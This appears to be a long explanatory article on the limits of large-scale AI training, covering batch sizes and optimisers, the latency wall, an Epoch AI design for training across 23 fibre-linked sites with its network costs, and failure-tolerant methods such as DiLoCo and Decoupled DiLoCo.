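The algorithm that turns gradients into updates also affects how large a batch can be. AdamW, the usual choice, adjusts the step size for each parameter separately. Muon, which DeepSeek used for most of the parameters in V4, treats each matrix of parameters as a whole. Khona and colleagues at Nvidia used each algorithm to train a model with 30 billion parameters on 3 trillion tokens. With Muon and 75 million tokens per batch, the model scored 74.0 on the knowledge test MMLU and 61.9 on coding. With AdamW and 25 million tokens per batch,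 it scored 73.4 and 62.2. Muon produced a similar model in about a third as many steps. In other tests, AdamW became less stable as batches grew, while Muon still worked at around 100 million tokens per batch.

The theoretical model already included part of this gain. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's simulations let the batch grow with the square root of the model's sparsity, the ratio of total parameters to parameters in use. Their rule would give batches of about 27 million tokens for DeepSeek-V3 and 43 million for V4-Pro. The actual batches were more than twice as large, which would raise both limits by a factor of about five. But DeepSeek has not shown that these sizes are below the critical batch size. It may have accepted some wasted computation to finish sooner.

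### Depth, faster links and longer runs

The wall is also inversely proportional to the square of the number of blocks. In the models that DeepMind trained to establish the Chinchilla rule, the number of blocks grew as roughly the 0.27th power of the number of parameters. If that continued, a model with 440 trillion parameters would have about 790 blocks rather than 100. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph kept both the number of blocks and the batch size fixed in their simple calculation because they expected the two to grow at similar rates, and only the ratio of batch size to number of blocks matters.

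DeepSeek's models have not followed this pattern. Between V3 and V4-Pro, the total parameter count grew 2.4-fold and the batch size 1.5-fold, but the number of layers stayed at 61. Two models from one company are weak evidence of a trend. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph also found little research on how much performance a large model loses by being wide instead of deep.

If batches keep growing much faster than depth, the wall soon becomes irrelevant. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph put it at about 3 × 10^36 FLOP using a steep batch-size rule that DeepSeek published in 2024. A run that large would take more energy than the world uses in a year. Bergsma and colleagues' rule, combined with the Chinchilla models' depth, puts the wall at around 10^36. This second estimate extrapolates from datasets of less than a trillion tokens to more than a million trillion, so it shows only how sensitive the estimate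 is to the exponent.

Better hardware could also help, but improving only one part is not enough. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph simulated H100 machines with faster communication. NVLink is Nvidia's high-speed connection between chips in the same server or rack.

| Hardware | Utilisation limit, all parameters in use |
|---|---|
| H100 servers joined by InfiniBand | 2 × 10^28 FLOP |
| All delays ten times shorter | 10^29 FLOP |
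| NVLink speed between all chips | 4 × 10^29 FLOP |
| Both improvements | 5 × 10^31 FLOP |

They expect present technology to cut delays by at most about tenfold, because that would bring the delay of an exchange between chips down to only a few times that of reading a chip's own memory. Progress has been slow, and according to Epoch AI, latency has improved less since 2017 than any other relevant aspect of hardware.

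Nvidia has already moved some way towards the third row. NVLink joins 8 chips in a standard H100 server and 72 in a GB200 rack. In Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's formula, the utilisation limit grows with the square of the number of chips in such a group if everything else grows in proportion, so this change multiplies the limit by 81. But a GB200 chip is about 2.5 times as fast as an H100, which divides the limit by about 6 if the links between racks are no faster per chip than those between H100 servers. Together, these changes raise the limit by a factor of 13, to about 2.6 × 10^29 FLOP.

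The three-month deadline is also a choice. Both limits grow with the square of the training time, so a nine-month run could be nine times as large. The same machine does only three times as much work in nine months as in three, so its run would be a third as large relative to either limit.

### Could one run use a yottaFLOP/s machine?

The larger racks and DeepSeek-V3's batch size and sparsity raise the utilisation limit independently, so their effects can be multiplied. Multiplying the original 2 × 10^28 FLOP by 13 and by 14 gives about 3.6 × 10^30, slightly more than the 2.6 × 10^30 that a yottaFLOP/s machine would do in 100 days. The latency wall, at 3 × 10^32, is about 100 times higher than that 100-day run.

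So the theoretical model no longer implies that a yottaFLOP/s machine would waste most of its capacity on a single synchronous run. But the margin is very small for a calculation that could be off by a factor of ten or more. The calculation also assumes that links improve as fast as chips, and Nvidia's record from the A100 to the H100 shows that they may not. If chips became three times as fast and memory kept pace but the links between racks did not improve, the utilisation limit would fall by a factor of nine.

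Reliability may be a bigger problem. A yottaFLOP/s machine would need about 57 million of Nvidia's Rubin chips, and in a synchronous run any one of them can hold up the rest. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph left failures out of their calculation, and considered them difficult but probably manageable in clusters of a million chips or more.

Cost could also stop such a run before data movement does. At September 2024 rental prices, a run of 10^30 FLOP on H100 chips would have cost more than a trillion dollars.

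## Can one run stay in step across several distant sites?

A developer that cannot get enough power at one site can build several smaller sites and connect them with optical fibre. Koley and Singh (2026) of Google explain in *How we evolved Google’s global and data center networks* that electricity is far harder to move than data. But in a synchronous run, every site has to wait in each step for signals from sites that may be hundreds of kilometres away.

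The sites would therefore use data parallelism, which needs only one exchange of gradients per step. Each site holds at least one complete copy of the model, so the more frequent exchanges stay within the site. Whether this works depends on how long the gradient exchange takes compared with the rest of the step.

### Epoch AI's design for 23 sites

The 10 GW training run that Epoch AI sketched in 2025 is a design of this kind. Epoch AI picked 23 gas power plants in the eastern United States, each with about 300 to 800 MW of spare capacity, and imagined a data centre near each of them. A ring of fibre 4,800 km long connects the sites. Together they hold 3.7 million GB200 chips and do about 100 times the work of Grok 4's training run in 100 days. The other numbers follow from these:

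1. The run can train a model with 4 trillion parameters in use on 2,000 trillion tokens. Epoch AI assumed 18 times as many parameters in total, as in DeepSeek-V3, which makes 72 trillion.
2. With batches of 1.1 billion tokens, the critical size by Bergsma and colleagues' rule, each step takes about 4.8 seconds.
3. Epoch AI wanted the exchange to add no more than 5% to each step, or about 240 milliseconds.
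4. At 5 microseconds per kilometre, light needs 24 milliseconds for the whole ring. Switches at the 23 sites add less than a millisecond.
5. At 16 bits per parameter, the gradient of the whole model is 1.15 petabits (1.15 × 10^15 bits).
6. To send this in the remaining 215 milliseconds, each link must carry at least 5.3 petabits per second. Epoch AI chose 6, which takes 192 milliseconds. With the signal delay, the exchange takes about 220 milliseconds, or 4.5% of a step.

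The run would therefore take at most 105 days instead of 100.

The signals have to cover the length of the ring only once because they travel in both directions. For each part of the gradient, two running totals travel in opposite directions, and each site adds its own numbers to the total that reaches it. The totals meet halfway round, where a site adds them together and sends the result back both ways. The sites divide the gradient into 23 parts, each with a different meeting point, to spread the traffic across all the links. Each link carries roughly one full gradient in each direction.

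The 5% is a worst case. The backward pass starts with the last layer, so the sites can begin exchanging that layer's gradients while still calculating the others.

Each site would also have enough network ports. The smallest has about 1,530 racks that can each send 28.8 terabits per second, or 44 petabits per second in total, while its two long-distance links need 12 petabits per second.

### What the network would cost

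No ordinary long-distance connection comes close to 6 petabits per second. The transatlantic cable MAREA carries 0.2 petabits per second, and Microsoft's entire long-distance backbone carried just over 2 in 2025, according to Converge Digest. But a cable on land can hold many fibres. One pair of fibres carries 64 channels of 800 gigabits per second each, so a link of 6 petabits per second needs about 120 pairs.

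| Item | Calculation | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Laying the cable | 4,800 km × $53,300 | $256 million |
| Fibre | 4,800 km × 120 pairs × $57 | $33 million |
| Switches | 23 sites × 236 × $21,600 | $117 million |
| Whole network | | about $410 million |
| Data-centre buildings | 10 GW × $9 million per MW | $90 billion |
| Racks of chips | 51,000 × $3 million | $150 billion |

The estimate that the network costs less than 0.2% as much as the buildings and chips is too low because it leaves out transceivers, the devices that turn electrical signals into light and back. Each channel needs one at each end, or about 345,000 for the whole ring. At an illustrative $10,000 each, they would cost $3.5 billion, over eight times as much as everything else in the network. That is still only 1.4% of the cost of the buildings and chips, so Epoch AI's conclusion that the network is affordable holds.

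### What if the batch has to be smaller?

The batch size is the least certain number in the design. Bergsma and colleagues' experiments used less than a trillion tokens, and Epoch AI extended their batch-size rule to 2,000 trillion. Under that rule, DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash could have used about 200 million tokens per step, twice as many as it did.

The table shows what happens if the largest usable batch is ten times smaller than Epoch AI assumed, which is close to DeepSeek's current practice.

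| Batch size (tokens) | 1.1 billion | 110 million |
|---|---|---|
| Steps | 1.8 million | 18 million |
| Computing time per step | 4.8 s | 0.48 s |
| Exchange per step | 0.22 s | 0.22 s |
| Added time without overlap | 4.5% | 45% |
| Length of the run | 105 days | 145 days |

The exchange takes as long as before because the size of the gradient does not depend on the batch size. Faster links could not bring the added time back to 5%, because that would leave only 24 milliseconds per exchange, and the signal delay alone takes that long. Links of 16 petabits per second would cut the added time to about 20%, and the smallest site would still have enough ports for two of them.

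Overlapping the exchange with the backward pass would help more. The backward pass takes about two thirds of the computing time, or 0.32 seconds in this case, which is longer than the exchange. If the sites could send most of the gradient during that time, they would lose much less than 45%. A tenfold error in the batch size would therefore make the run slower and harder to engineer, but not impossible.

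Even if the rule is right, the developer might prefer a smaller batch. At a tenth of the critical batch size, a run needs only about 55% as many tokens in total as at the critical size. The version with the 110-million-token batch would then produce an equally good model in about 80 days, including the exchanges. But each chip would have only 30 tokens to process per step, and the chips probably could not work efficiently with so few.

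The type of model also matters, because the sites exchange gradients for all the parameters, not just those used for one token. If the model had 33 times as many total parameters as it uses per token, like DeepSeek-V4-Pro, instead of 18 times, it would have 132 trillion parameters, and the exchange would add about 8%.

### Other weak points

Epoch AI assumed that training is efficient within each site. An average site would have about 160,000 chips and process 48 million tokens of each batch. Microsoft and Google advertise networks for more than 100,000 chips at one site, but neither has published the utilisation of a training run on that many chips.

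One slow site would also hold up the other 22. Patel and colleagues describe a run at the Chinese company ByteDance in which more and more chips slowed slightly. Utilisation fell from 40% to 30% until engineers removed the slow chips and restarted.

Permits may be a bigger obstacle than the price of the fibre. Epoch AI expects permission for cables across several states to be complicated, and each site also needs its own building permits, skilled workers and materials. A large cloud company can avoid some of this by using fibre it already owns. According to Microsoft's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta*, the company built some of the 120,000 miles of fibre in its AI network and repurposed some that it had acquired years earlier. If that figure counts every strand separately, as the industry usually does, Epoch AI's ring would need about six times as much.

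Long links also add points of failure. If one cable breaks, the sites can still exchange data the other way round the ring, but a second break would split the network in two. Epoch AI does not estimate how long such failures would delay a training run.

It does estimate the delay from transmission errors. With at most one wrong bit in 10^15, the sites would have to resend about one packet per exchange, which takes a millisecond. Real networks can be worse because they also lose packets when too much data arrives at once. According to *GeoPipe* (2025), connections between data centres lose more packets than those inside one. Kannan Raj, who designs AI infrastructure at Oracle, told a conference in March 2026 that a common method for moving data between AI chips tolerates network problems very poorly, and that links sometimes drop out unpredictably (reported by RCR Wireless). *GeoPipe* describes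 an optical network designed to lose no packets, but its developers tested it with only 64 chips in three data centres.

### What companies have done so far

The industry calls linking separate sites "scale-across", a term Raj used for distances from 10 km to thousands of kilometres. The table lists the main public cases, but only the two Gemini runs are completed frontier runs.

| Case | Distance | Link speed | Measured loss | Status |
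|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Ultra, 2023 | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | 3% of time, including failures | Completed frontier run |
| Gemini 2.5, 2025 | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | 7% of time, including failures | Completed frontier run |
| NVIDIA's 340-billion-parameter test, 2025 | 1,000 km | Undisclosed | 4% of speed | Test with 3,072 chips |
| Microsoft Fairwater | 1,100 km | Up to 400 terabits/s | None published | Announced capability |
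| Google Virgo, across sites | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | None published | Announced capability |
| WhiteFiber, 2026 | 83 km | 111–136 terabits/s | No figure in the announcements | Test with one rack per site |

Google trained Gemini Ultra on superpods, which are groups of 4,096 of its own TPU chips. According to *Gemini* (2023), Google's report on the model, chips within a superpod shared the work of running the model, and the superpods exchanged gradients across several data centres. Thomas Kurian, the head of Google Cloud, told DCD that the run used multiple sites but would not say how many.

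The Gemini sites may have been close together. In 2024, Patel and colleagues identified three Google sites around Omaha about 24 km apart, and a fourth about 80 km away. Epoch AI suspects that Gemini 2.5 was trained in two to four neighbouring buildings, drawing between 20 and 200 MW in total. The Gemini runs therefore show that a frontier model can train in step across several data centres, but not that it can do so over 1,000 km.

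Goodput, the share of time that went into useful training rather than being lost to failures and restarts, was 97% for the first Gemini generation and 93% for the larger Gemini 2.5 run (Jouppi, Lakshmanamurthy and colleagues, 2026, *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood*).

According to *Gemini 2.5* (2025), the chips spent 93.4% of the time computing. Half of the remaining 6.6% went on rearranging the machine after failures, and half on rare cases in which this did not work, so that figure does not measure how much distance slows training. Hardware failures interrupted the run several times an hour. Each time, the system dropped the affected group of chips and continued at about 97% of full speed, which reduced the delay from ten minutes or more to tens of seconds.

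About 4.5% of the steps were repeats, so closer to 89% of the time produced new progress. Google gives no separate figure for the time chips spent waiting for gradients from other data centres.

Microsoft's goodput was only 90% when it trained its model MAI-Base-1 on 8,192 chips at a single site, according to Lockwood, who keeps detailed notes on AI supercomputers. The companies may measure goodput differently, but handling failures well seems to matter at least as much as keeping all the chips at one site.

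OpenAI has also confirmed that it trained GPT-4.5 on several clusters, as Lockwood notes. It is not clear how far apart they were.

The best public measurement of how distance affects training comes from NVIDIA. It trained its 340-billion-parameter model Nemotron-4 on 3,072 chips in Chicago, then on the same number split between Chicago and Ashburn, Virginia. Chip utilisation fell from 51% to 49%.

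NVIDIA kept the loss small in two ways. Each site first added up its own gradients, so its chips did not each have to send theirs over the long link. The software also divided the data into chunks and sent them while the chips kept computing.

The result contradicts what Patel and colleagues wrote in 2024, that the 43-millisecond round-trip signal delay between the US coasts would be hard for ordinary synchronous training to overcome. NVIDIA's delay was half as long, and the run lost only 4% of its speed. A delay of this size matters little if it occurs once per step and the step takes several seconds.

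The 21 milliseconds that NVIDIA measured is twice the time light needs for a 2,000 km round trip through fibre. The cables probably did not take the shortest route, and network equipment adds some delay. If the delay in Epoch AI's ring were also twice the light travel time, the exchange would take about 240 milliseconds, which is still 5% of a step. With the smaller batch, the signal delay alone would add 10%.

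The main weakness of NVIDIA's test is its small size. Epoch AI's design has about 1,200 times as many chips and a model with 200 times as many parameters.

In November 2025, Microsoft announced that it had linked its Fairwater data centres in Wisconsin and Atlanta, which are roughly 700 miles apart according to GeekWire. The company describes them as part of a network of sites that can work on a single training job. Scott Guthrie, who runs its cloud business, had earlier said the network's capacity was up to 400 terabits per second.

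Microsoft has not named a model that it or OpenAI trained across the two sites. The first Wisconsin building began operating only in April 2026, according to Epoch AI. OpenAI has trained several models with a network protocol that it uses in the Fairwater machines and in Abilene, but it has not said whether any run used more than one site. When Microsoft announced the link, Mark Russinovich, its technology chief for cloud computing, said that nobody had really run into the problem of training across regions yet, because nobody else had reached the necessary scale.

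Google's newest network, Virgo, connects up to 134,000 chips and can carry 47 petabits per second between the two halves of the machine (Siman-Tov and Singh (2026), *Introducing Virgo Network, Google’s scale-out AI data center fabric*). That is nearly eight times the speed of one link in Epoch AI's ring, but over much shorter distances. An older network, Jupiter, connects separate sites. Google Cloud advertises training clusters of more than a million chips across several sites. Koley and Singh promise that speed will rise nearly in proportion to the number of chips up to that size, but they do not report a run that achieved this.

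Smaller companies have begun to sell similar connections. In July 2026, the network supplier DriveNets (2026) announced that it had linked two data centres for the cloud company WhiteFiber, and called this the first commercial deployment of its kind. But WhiteFiber described the same result as research and development testing, and said a commercial launch would follow.

A signal takes 0.9 milliseconds to travel between the sites and back, only 8% longer than light takes through the fibre. Haim, a marketing director at DriveNets, writes in *Inside WhiteFiber’s long-distance scale-across deployment* that training ran nearly as fast as at a single site, even with the methods that exchange the most data. But the validation DriveNets announced used one rack of chips at each site, so it shows little about how the link would perform with thousands of chips sending data at once.

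### Are today's links fast enough?

The next table shows how long two sites would take to exchange 16-bit gradients at three link speeds, excluding signal delay. The Microsoft times apply only if one pair of sites can use the full 400 terabits per second.

| Total parameters | WhiteFiber (136 terabits/s) | Microsoft (400 terabits/s) | Epoch AI's design (6 petabits/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6 trillion (DeepSeek-V4-Pro) | 0.19 s | 0.06 s | 0.004 s |
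| 10 trillion | 1.2 s | 0.4 s | 0.03 s |
| 72 trillion | 8.5 s | 2.9 s | 0.19 s |

Either of the existing links would be fast enough for a model the size of V4-Pro. With 20-second steps, even the slower link would add less than 1% to the time each step takes. Microsoft's network could also handle xAI's 10-trillion-parameter model if each training step took about ten seconds.

For Epoch AI's 72-trillion-parameter model, exchanging gradients at 400 terabits per second would make each step 60% longer unless the exchange overlapped with the computation. Microsoft says its Fairwater network will support models with hundreds of trillions of parameters. At 16 bits per parameter and the same link speed, every 100 trillion parameters would add four seconds to the exchange, so such models would need faster links, much longer steps or compressed gradients.

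Tom's Hardware's *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters* lists congestion and the time lost in synchronising the sites as limits alongside link speed. It concludes that two large clusters with a fast connection do not necessarily behave like one machine.

### When would a company split a run?

Epoch AI expects companies to prefer one large campus as long as they can get enough power there. A single site has fewer links that can fail, and makes it simpler to schedule the work, save the model's progress and keep the chips in step.

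A single large campus also leaves the developer free to change methods. Any method that works across distant sites also works on one campus, but not every method that works on one campus works across distant sites. Suppose a developer split each layer of a 100-block model between two sites 1,000 km apart. Each step would need 400 exchanges in a row, and the signal delay alone would add at least two seconds. If a new method needed this much communication, a company with 23 smaller campuses instead of one big one could not use it.

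Distance matters even within a site. Microsoft designed its Fairwater data centres with two storeys to shorten the cables between racks, according to the company's *Infinite scale* (2025).

Developers are still planning for very large campuses. The data-centre builder Crusoe has designed a 1.8 GW site in Wyoming that it says could grow to 10 GW.

Using several sites has advantages beyond easier access to power. The developer can keep adding sites after the original campus is full. If one site has to cut its power use when local demand peaks, the developer can give it a smaller share of each batch so the other sites do not have to wait for it.

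Keeping a growing number of chips in step is no easier when a run is split across sites. Google's Douillard (2026) cites this difficulty as a reason for *Decoupled DiLoCo*, a method in which groups of chips train separately for longer periods.

Epoch AI expects companies to split training across distant sites only when they have no better option, and to prefer splitting it for clusters above 10 GW. Each site would then have between a few hundred megawatts and a few gigawatts. Epoch AI separately forecasts that the largest run will need 4 to 16 GW in 2030, which would put the change at around the end of the decade. The change could come later if the largest runs have already fallen behind their historical growth trend, as the public estimates suggest.

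## Can groups of chips train together without staying in step?

Fast fibre can keep distant sites in step, but chips still break, and one failure halts a synchronous run whether the machine fills one hall or spans a continent. Larger machines fail more often. One way to limit the damage is to divide the chips into groups that train separately and merge their models only occasionally.

### How often a large machine fails

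If chips fail independently of one another, then

time between failures of the machine = time between failures of one chip ÷ number of chips

*Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026) assumes that each chip fails once a year. At that rate, a machine with 150,000 chips has a failure every 3.5 minutes, and one with 1.2 million chips has a failure every 26 seconds. Modern AI clusters have more than 100,000 chips, according to Tom's Hardware, so the smaller machine is no longer unusual. A run on all 550,000 chips at Colossus 2 would have a failure about once a minute. A yottaFLOP/s machine with 57 million Rubin chips would have nearly two failures a second, so it could not finish a training step of several seconds without one.

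Real clusters may do somewhat better. Meta's researchers found an average of 7.9 hours between failures on 1,024 chips and 1.8 hours on 16,384, according to *Clockwork.io Introduces A New Class of Fault Tolerance* (2026), a press release from a company that sells software for surviving failures. Multiplying these times by the number of chips gives one failure per chip every 0.9 years in the smaller cluster and every 3.4 years in the larger. The assumption of one failure per chip per year therefore fits the smaller cluster but overstates the larger cluster's failure rate by a factor of about three.

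How much time a failure wastes depends on how the system recovers. In the simplest method, the developer saves the model at intervals, reloads the last saved copy after a failure and repeats the training steps since then. An elastic system drops the affected chips and continues with the rest, as Google's did for Gemini 2.5. Chips that run slowly, known as stragglers, also delay the others.

Douillard and colleagues simulated the goodput of machines of different sizes. Their program generates random failures, removes the affected block of chips for a random time, and adds a delay of tens of seconds whenever the machine loses or regains a block.

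| Chips | Time between failures | One group, not elastic | One group, elastic | 8 groups | 16 groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150,000 | 3.5 min | 72% | 88% | 98% | 99% |
| 600,000 | 53 s | 38% | 69% | 94% | 96% |
| 1.2 million | 26 s | 27% | 58% | 88% | 93% |
| 2.4 million | 13 s | 18% | 40% | 80% | 86% |

The elastic machine with 150,000 chips loses 12% of its time, or about 25 seconds per failure. With 1.2 million chips, the next failure often comes when the machine has barely recovered from the last. Dividing those chips into eight groups of 150,000 helps because a failure stops only one group. Each group loses 12% of its time, so the goodput is 88%. As a rule of thumb, M groups together have the same goodput as a single group with 1/M of the total chips.

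In Google's announcement of the method, Douillard compares this 88% with the 27% for a machine that is not elastic. The 58% is a fairer comparison because Google already trains elastically.

The advantage also shrinks if chips are more reliable. At the failure rate of Meta's larger cluster, 1.2 million chips would fail about as often as 360,000 do in the simulation. The table suggests that goodput would then be just under 80% for one elastic group and about 95% for eight.

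Recovering from each failure five times faster should help roughly as much as dividing the machine into five groups. Developers can keep spare chips running, ready to replace broken ones. NVIDIA's *Enhancing Goodput in Large-Scale LLM Training with Nonuniform Tensor Parallelism* describes an experimental method in which a group that has lost a chip divides its layers among the remaining chips and gives them more power to make up the lost speed. Clockwork.io's software moves the work of a failing chip to another one while training continues. All these methods keep the chips in step, so they avoid the risk that separate training makes the model worse.

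### How DiLoCo works

Researchers at Google DeepMind introduced DiLoCo, short for Distributed Low-Communication, in 2023. It adapts a technique for training a shared model on many phones without collecting their data. One round goes like this:

1. Every group starts with the same parameters, θ_old, and has its own share of the training text.
2. Each group trains separately for H steps, typically between 30 and a few hundred. The chips within a group still stay in step and exchange gradients as usual.
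3. Group m subtracts its new parameters from the old ones: Δ_m = θ_old − θ_m.
4. The groups average these differences: Δ = (Δ_1 + Δ_2 + … + Δ_M) / M.
5. A second algorithm, the outer optimiser, uses the average to update the old parameters.
6. Every group receives the result, θ_new, and starts the next round from it.

The outer optimiser could simply move the model to the average of the groups' parameters. DiLoCo works better with momentum, which carries some of the movement from earlier rounds into the present one:

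v_new = μ × v_old + Δ

θ_new = θ_old − η × (Δ + μ × v_new)

Here v is the accumulated movement, which starts at zero, μ is the share that carries over, usually 0.9, and η is the outer learning rate. Suppose a parameter starts at 1.00 and four groups move it to 1.04, 1.06, 1.10 and 1.20. The average is 1.10, so Δ is −0.10. With μ = 0.9 and η = 0.8, the first update moves the parameter to 1.152, which is further than the groups' average. Later updates become larger if the groups keep moving the parameter in the same direction, but the movements partly cancel if the direction alternates.

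Each exchange involves as many numbers as a gradient exchange but happens only once every H steps, so total traffic falls by a factor of H. The result differs from that of synchronous training, however, because the groups' models drift apart between exchanges. *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (Charles, Teston and colleagues, 2025) points out that Δ is generally not the gradient of any function. No theory guarantees that the method will produce a good model, so the evidence for it comes from experiments.

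Charles and colleagues also simulated how fast a connection the method needs. For a model the size of DeepSeek-V3, with steps of 20 seconds, ordinary data parallelism needed 687 gigabits per second to keep the chips computing 95% of the time. DiLoCo needed 72 when it exchanged parameters every 100 steps. This large reduction matters much more to someone with an ordinary connection than to Microsoft, whose fibre can carry up to 400 terabits per second, almost 600 times what data parallelism needed here. For a company with its own fibre, failures are a better reason than bandwidth to let groups of chips train out of step.

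### Removing the waiting

In the original DiLoCo, one slow or broken group can still delay the others, because all the groups have to synchronize at the end of each round. The connection between groups also sits idle for most of the round and then has to carry the entire model at once.

Streaming DiLoCo, published in 2025, spreads out the traffic by dividing the model's parameters into fragments and exchanging them at different times. With 24 fragments and rounds of 24 steps, for example, the groups exchange a different fragment at each step. They keep training while a fragment is in transit and insert the merged version a few steps later. But they still have to stay in step with one another.

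Decoupled DiLoCo, which Google announced in April 2026, removes that requirement. Each group, which Google calls a learner, trains at its own speed without waiting for the others. A central program called the syncer collects fragments, merges them and sends them back. It holds only the model's parameters and the state of the outer optimiser, so it can run on ordinary processors, which break down less often than AI chips.

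The syncer does not need to hear from every group. It waits for a minimum number, called a quorum, and in most of Google's experiments the quorum was a single group. On its own this would work badly, because the syncer would often merge only one group's fragment. It therefore waits a little longer, for a grace window that fits into the time available:

slack = τ × step time − (time to reach the quorum + time to exchange the fragment)

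τ is the number of steps for which a fragment may be on its way. If τ is 2, a step takes 5 seconds, the quorum takes 1 second and the exchange takes 3, there are 6 seconds of slack. The syncer can use part of that time to let slower groups join without delaying anybody.

Groups that have done more work count for more in the merger. The weight of a group is

weight = tokens processed × (tokens processed ÷ steps taken)

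A group that took half the usual number of steps with batches of the usual size gets half the weight. If it instead took the usual number of steps with half-sized batches, it gets a quarter, because it processed half as much text and each step was noisier.

A group that stops briefly resumes with slightly outdated parameters, and the stream of merged fragments brings it up to date. After a longer failure, it copies the model and the state of its inner optimiser from a healthy group while that group keeps training. Because the result depends on which groups finish first, two runs would normally end with different parameters. To make debugging possible, the system logs every exchange and failure and can replay a run exactly from the log.

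### What Google's tests found

Douillard and colleagues tested the method on versions of Google's Gemma 4 models, using on the order of a thousand real chips and simulating the failures of a much larger machine. When the simulation removed a block of chips, the real run processed a correspondingly smaller batch or lost a group of chips for a while. The table shows the average benchmark scores of a model with 5 billion parameters after training on 1 trillion tokens.

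| Method | Simulated machine | Goodput | Text score | Image score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elastic data parallelism | No failures | 100% | 70.1 | 58.7 |
| Elastic data parallelism | 1.2 million chips | 58% | 69.7 | 59.4 |
| Decoupled DiLoCo, 8 groups | No failures | 100% | 69.8 | 58.8 |
| Decoupled DiLoCo, 8 groups | 1.2 million chips | 88% | 69.8 | 58.6 |

The scores are practically equal, even with a simulated failure every 26 seconds. Models with 2 billion and 9 billion parameters also matched data parallelism, as did two mixture-of-experts models that used 2.8 billion and 3.8 billion parameters per token. The mixture-of-experts result is less obvious because such models need to spread tokens evenly over their experts, and with Decoupled DiLoCo each group can balance only its own tokens.

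These experiments are good evidence that frequent interruptions do little harm to what a small model learns. The 88% figure is less certain because it comes from the simulation, not from a machine with a million chips. The simulated failures were also independent, whereas a power cut or faulty software update can stop thousands of chips at once.

A separate test combined two generations of Google's TPU chips, v6e and v5p, in one run. The slowest group was 18% slower than the fastest, and the researchers added another 10% of random variation in speed. They trained a model with 2 billion parameters under three rules for merging:

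| When the syncer merges | Goodput | Text score | Image score |
|---|---|---|---|
| After all eight groups have reported | 84% | 54.4 | 37.6 |
| As soon as one group has reported | 100% | 51.4 | 25.7 |
| After one group and a grace window | 100% | 55.3 | 37.0 |

With the grace window, the groups no longer had to wait for the slowest one, and the model was about as good. Without it, the image score fell by nearly a third. Decoupling can therefore harm the model if too few groups contribute to each merger.

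Developers could also use such a system to borrow chips that are free for only part of the day. Douillard and colleagues started with four groups and added between one and twelve more for half of the run's computation. When they doubled the number of groups this way, Decoupled DiLoCo finished in 75% of the original time, as fast as possible even if adding and removing chips took no time. Data parallelism took 102% of the original time, because moving the model to the new chips and exchanging gradients with them took up all the time saved.

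In the last test, Google trained a model with 12 billion parameters on eight groups of chips physically spread across four regions of the United States, over connections of 2 to 5 gigabits per second. Steps took about as long as when all the groups were in one data centre. Douillard announced that this was more than 20 times faster than conventional methods, but the research paper calls the comparison "somewhat contrived", since nobody had reserved enough bandwidth for data parallelism. NVIDIA's synchronous run over a suitable link between Chicago and Virginia lost only 4% of its speed.

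In Google's test, limited bandwidth mattered far more than distance. At 16 bits per parameter, sending the whole model over a link of 5 gigabits per second takes about 38 seconds, while light crosses the United States through fibre in a few hundredths of a second. Decoupled DiLoCo sends only one of the model's 24 fragments at each step, which takes about 1.6 seconds on average and can happen while training continues.

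### Does separate training make a worse model?

Charles and colleagues made the most systematic comparison of DiLoCo and data parallelism. They trained models with 35 million to 2.4 billion parameters on 20 tokens per parameter, tuning the learning rates and batch sizes separately for each method. They then used the trends to choose settings for models with 4 billion and 10 billion parameters. The table shows how much higher or lower DiLoCo's loss was than data parallelism's, with an exchange every 30 steps.

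| Parameters | 2 groups | 4 groups | 8 groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 million | +0.7% | +2.0% | +3.9% |
| 550 million | +0.2% | +0.7% | +1.7% |
| 2.4 billion | −0.1% | +0.3% | +1.1% |
| 4 billion | −0.2% | +0.2% | not tested |
| 10 billion | −0.2% | +0.3% | not tested |

Using more groups makes the model worse, but the penalty shrinks as models grow. With two groups, DiLoCo slightly outperforms ordinary training. Part of that lead comes from its outer optimiser rather than from separate training, because DiLoCo with a single group, which is an ordinary run plus the outer optimiser, did equally well at 10 billion parameters. A developer who keeps all the chips in step could get the same benefit.

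The trend is also less reassuring for four groups than for two. Charles and colleagues fitted a curve of the form L = A × N^α to the losses, where N is the number of parameters. The curves for data parallelism and for DiLoCo with four groups cross at roughly 4 billion parameters, so DiLoCo should have been slightly better at 10 billion. It was 0.3% worse, a slightly larger gap than at 4 billion. The researchers did not tune the settings of the two largest models, which may explain the discrepancy. For eight groups, the curves cross at about 10 billion parameters, but they did not train a model of that size with eight groups.

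Because loss falls slowly with computation, a 0.3% difference in loss corresponds to a much larger difference in computation. According to the fitted curve, data parallelism could match the loss of the 10-billion-parameter DiLoCo model with about 6% less computation. In Google's simulation, using four groups raises goodput from 88% to 96% on 150,000 chips, a gain of 9%, and from 58% to 82% on 1.2 million chips, a gain of 41%. If the penalty stays at this level, four groups would have little net benefit on 150,000 chips but a clear one on 1.2 million.

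Another advantage of DiLoCo, which could matter for the latency wall, is that its best batch size is larger than data parallelism's and grows with the number of groups. At 10 billion parameters, the fitted rules give a total batch about 4.6 times as large with four groups as with data parallelism. Each group then processes a batch of roughly the usual size, and the run needs about 4.6 times fewer sequential steps.

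### The nanochat experiment

Developers want a model that does well after further training, and loss is only a stand-in for that. Acker, Becker and colleagues (2025) tested this in *What happens when nanochat meets DiLoCo?* using nanochat, a small open-source program that covers every stage of building a chatbot. They pretrained a model with about 550 million parameters on eight chips, treating each chip as a separate group and merging every 100 steps. Then they trained it on conversations and exercises. In another version, they used DiLoCo only for pretraining and kept the chips in step afterwards.

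| Final score | In step throughout | DiLoCo throughout | DiLoCo, then in step |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 33.0% | 24.7% | 24.5% |
| Easy science questions (ARC-Easy) | 43.6% | 24.0% | 24.7% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 5.6% | 4.5% | 3.1% |
| Programming (HumanEval) | 7.4% | 6.1% | 3.7% |

The DiLoCo models scored no better than guessing on MMLU, where each question has four possible answers. Returning to synchronous training did not fix the models. Acker and colleagues suggest that the groups' internal representations diverged during pretraining, and that averaging them produced a model that predicts text fairly well but cannot adapt to new tasks.

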